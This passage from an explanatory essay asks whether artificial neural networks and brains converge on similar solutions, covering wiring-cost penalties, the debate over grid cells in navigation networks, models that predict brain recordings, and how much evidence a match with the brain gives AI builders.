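Brains and machines might also converge because they face the same limits. In 2023 Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues at Cambridge gave each of 100 units in a recurrent network a fixed position in an imaginary box. The network had to remember where a goal was in a simple maze, then choose which of two steps led towards it. During training, they added a penalty for costly connections:

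γ Σ |*w*ᵢⱼ| × *d*ᵢⱼ × *c*ᵢⱼ,

where *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between two units, *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between them and *c*ᵢⱼ measures how easily signals can pass between them through the network as a whole.

Several features of real brains appeared together: units formed tightly connected clusters with a few links between them, units with similar roles ended up close together, and single units responded to mixtures of information. The study penalised long connections, but its *c*ᵢⱼ term also favoured some wiring patterns over others, which people often leave out when they describe it.

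Networks without the distance penalty also learned the task, so the brain-like layout wasn't necessary. An engineer would want that layout mainly to save energy on a chip.

### Grid cells, the contested case

A grid cell fires when an animal is at any point of a triangular lattice across the floor. In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to work out a simulated rat's position from its speed and direction. Of the 512 units in one layer, 129 (25%) developed grid-like activity. The result became a leading example of convergence because nobody had programmed the grids in.

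In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete argued that researchers had, in effect, built grid patterns into their networks through other design choices. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track position. Most learned to do so, but few developed grids. Whether grids appeared depended largely on the target activity that each network had to reproduce, which researchers had modelled on place cells, neurons that fire at particular locations.

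Grids appeared reliably when each artificial place cell had a peak of activity surrounded by a ring of suppression. A network reproduces such a pattern most efficiently by combining waves of one particular length. If its units can't have negative activity, three sets of waves at 60 degrees to one another work well and together form a triangular lattice. The width of the ring sets the spacing of the grid. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the place cells more realistic, by varying their sizes or giving them several preferred locations, the grids tended to disappear.

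Ben Sorscher and colleagues replied that their theory had already predicted which conditions would produce grids, so failures under other conditions didn't count against it. That is a reasonable defence, but accepting it means giving up the claim that grids emerge simply because a network learns to navigate. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues obtained grids without any place-cell targets, by training a network directly for properties they thought a good code for position should have. This suggests that grids may be a good solution to some problem, though the researchers had to specify that problem much more precisely than just learning to navigate.

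### Predicting a brain and explaining it

Neuroscientists are now training large models directly on brain recordings. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* presents one that predicts how people's brains respond to films, podcasts and text. Its training used more than 1,000 hours of scans, and it covers 720 people, according to The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it*.

On November 11, 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault over whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how brains work. They also discussed whether an explanation has to include the body (The Transmitter, *Future of AI brain models sparks debate*, 2026).

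Mineault starts from the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that networks trained on enough varied data come to represent the world in the same way because they all learn from the same reality. If brains also represented the world in exactly this way, neuroscientists could just wait for AI to improve. Mineault treats convergence as the default but thinks researchers should study the differences between brains and networks, since these may reveal the brain's particular constraints and why it is robust.

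A model can predict something accurately without explaining it. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* describes an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. But when they trained it further to infer the forces involved, the implied law of gravity changed with the data they examined. A model of the brain could be equally accurate and still not give engineers a principle they could use.

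### What a match is worth to a builder

Gershman proposes looking for convergence between AI and the brain instead of taking inspiration from the brain. If engineers devise an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence of it in the brain, the match is a good clue that the algorithm is on the right track, at least for human-like intelligence. Gershman doesn't claim that a match is necessary or sufficient, and considers it most useful when existing benchmarks can't distinguish between candidate algorithms. Gershman also warns against reducing the brain to a single number for engineers to maximise.

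A match with the brain is stronger evidence that an algorithm is good if bad algorithms rarely match. Suppose 30% of good algorithms would pass a strict test against the brain, but only 5% of bad ones. The odds that an algorithm is good would then be six times as high after it passes. If a lenient test passes 90% of good algorithms and 80% of bad ones, passing multiplies those odds by only 1.1. The dopamine experiment looks more like the strict test, and many brain scores look more like the lenient one.

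Researchers also choose which matches to report. If they compare 20 unrelated algorithms with the brain, and each has a 5% chance of matching by accident, there is a 64% chance of at least one false match. Judging a match therefore requires counting the failures too, such as the thousands of networks that did not develop grids.

If every good network becomes brain-like by itself, requiring similarity to the brain excludes no good designs, but it may not save any work either. In most of these studies, the similarity appears only after training, when the builder can already measure directly how well the network performs. The requirement could save work only if a quick early test identified designs that would later succeed. Relying on such a test is risky because a laboratory that selected networks by their match to the brain after a little training would have preferred CORnet-S to the transformers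 that later overtook it.

A match between brains and networks may also come from the data rather than the learner. Photographs and a monkey's surroundings contain the same kinds of edges, surfaces and objects. Mahner and colleagues found that differences between training datasets didn't explain which dimensions networks share, but all those datasets consist of pictures that people chose to take or keep. The problem is worse for language models, because they learn from text that human brains produced. If the data explain the match, a builder with the right data can ignore the brain.

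### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers could separate the effect of the data from that of the task by training identical networks on the same photographs, some to recognise objects and others to identify the camera that took each picture. If both groups matched the visual cortex equally well, the match would more likely come from the photographs or the networks' design than from the task. If only the object-recognition networks matched it, the task would be the likelier cause. Researchers could also raise mice in virtual surroundings with unusual visual patterns, then check whether networks trained on those patterns predict the mice's brain activity better than networks trained on ordinary scenes.

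Researchers should also choose images and sentences on which rival models make different predictions. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte discusses this approach in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026). In the example of animals on grass, a photograph of a cow on a beach would distinguish a model that recognises animals from one that detects green.

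An engineer needs to know whether making a network more brain-like improves it. Gokce and colleagues found that further training on brain recordings produced a moderately better match, which generally carried over to recordings from other experiments. Linsley and colleagues report that training networks to rely on the same parts of an image as people do improved their match to IT and made their responses to deliberately misleading images more human-like. Training can therefore add some similarity that scale doesn't. To test whether that similarity is useful, researchers could train networks of several sizes with real brain recordings as an extra target, and train matching networks with the same recordings paired with the wrong images. If the real recordings improved performance on unfamiliar tasks, and the advantage lasted as the networks grew, similarity to the brain would be worth requiring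 even though it often arises by itself.
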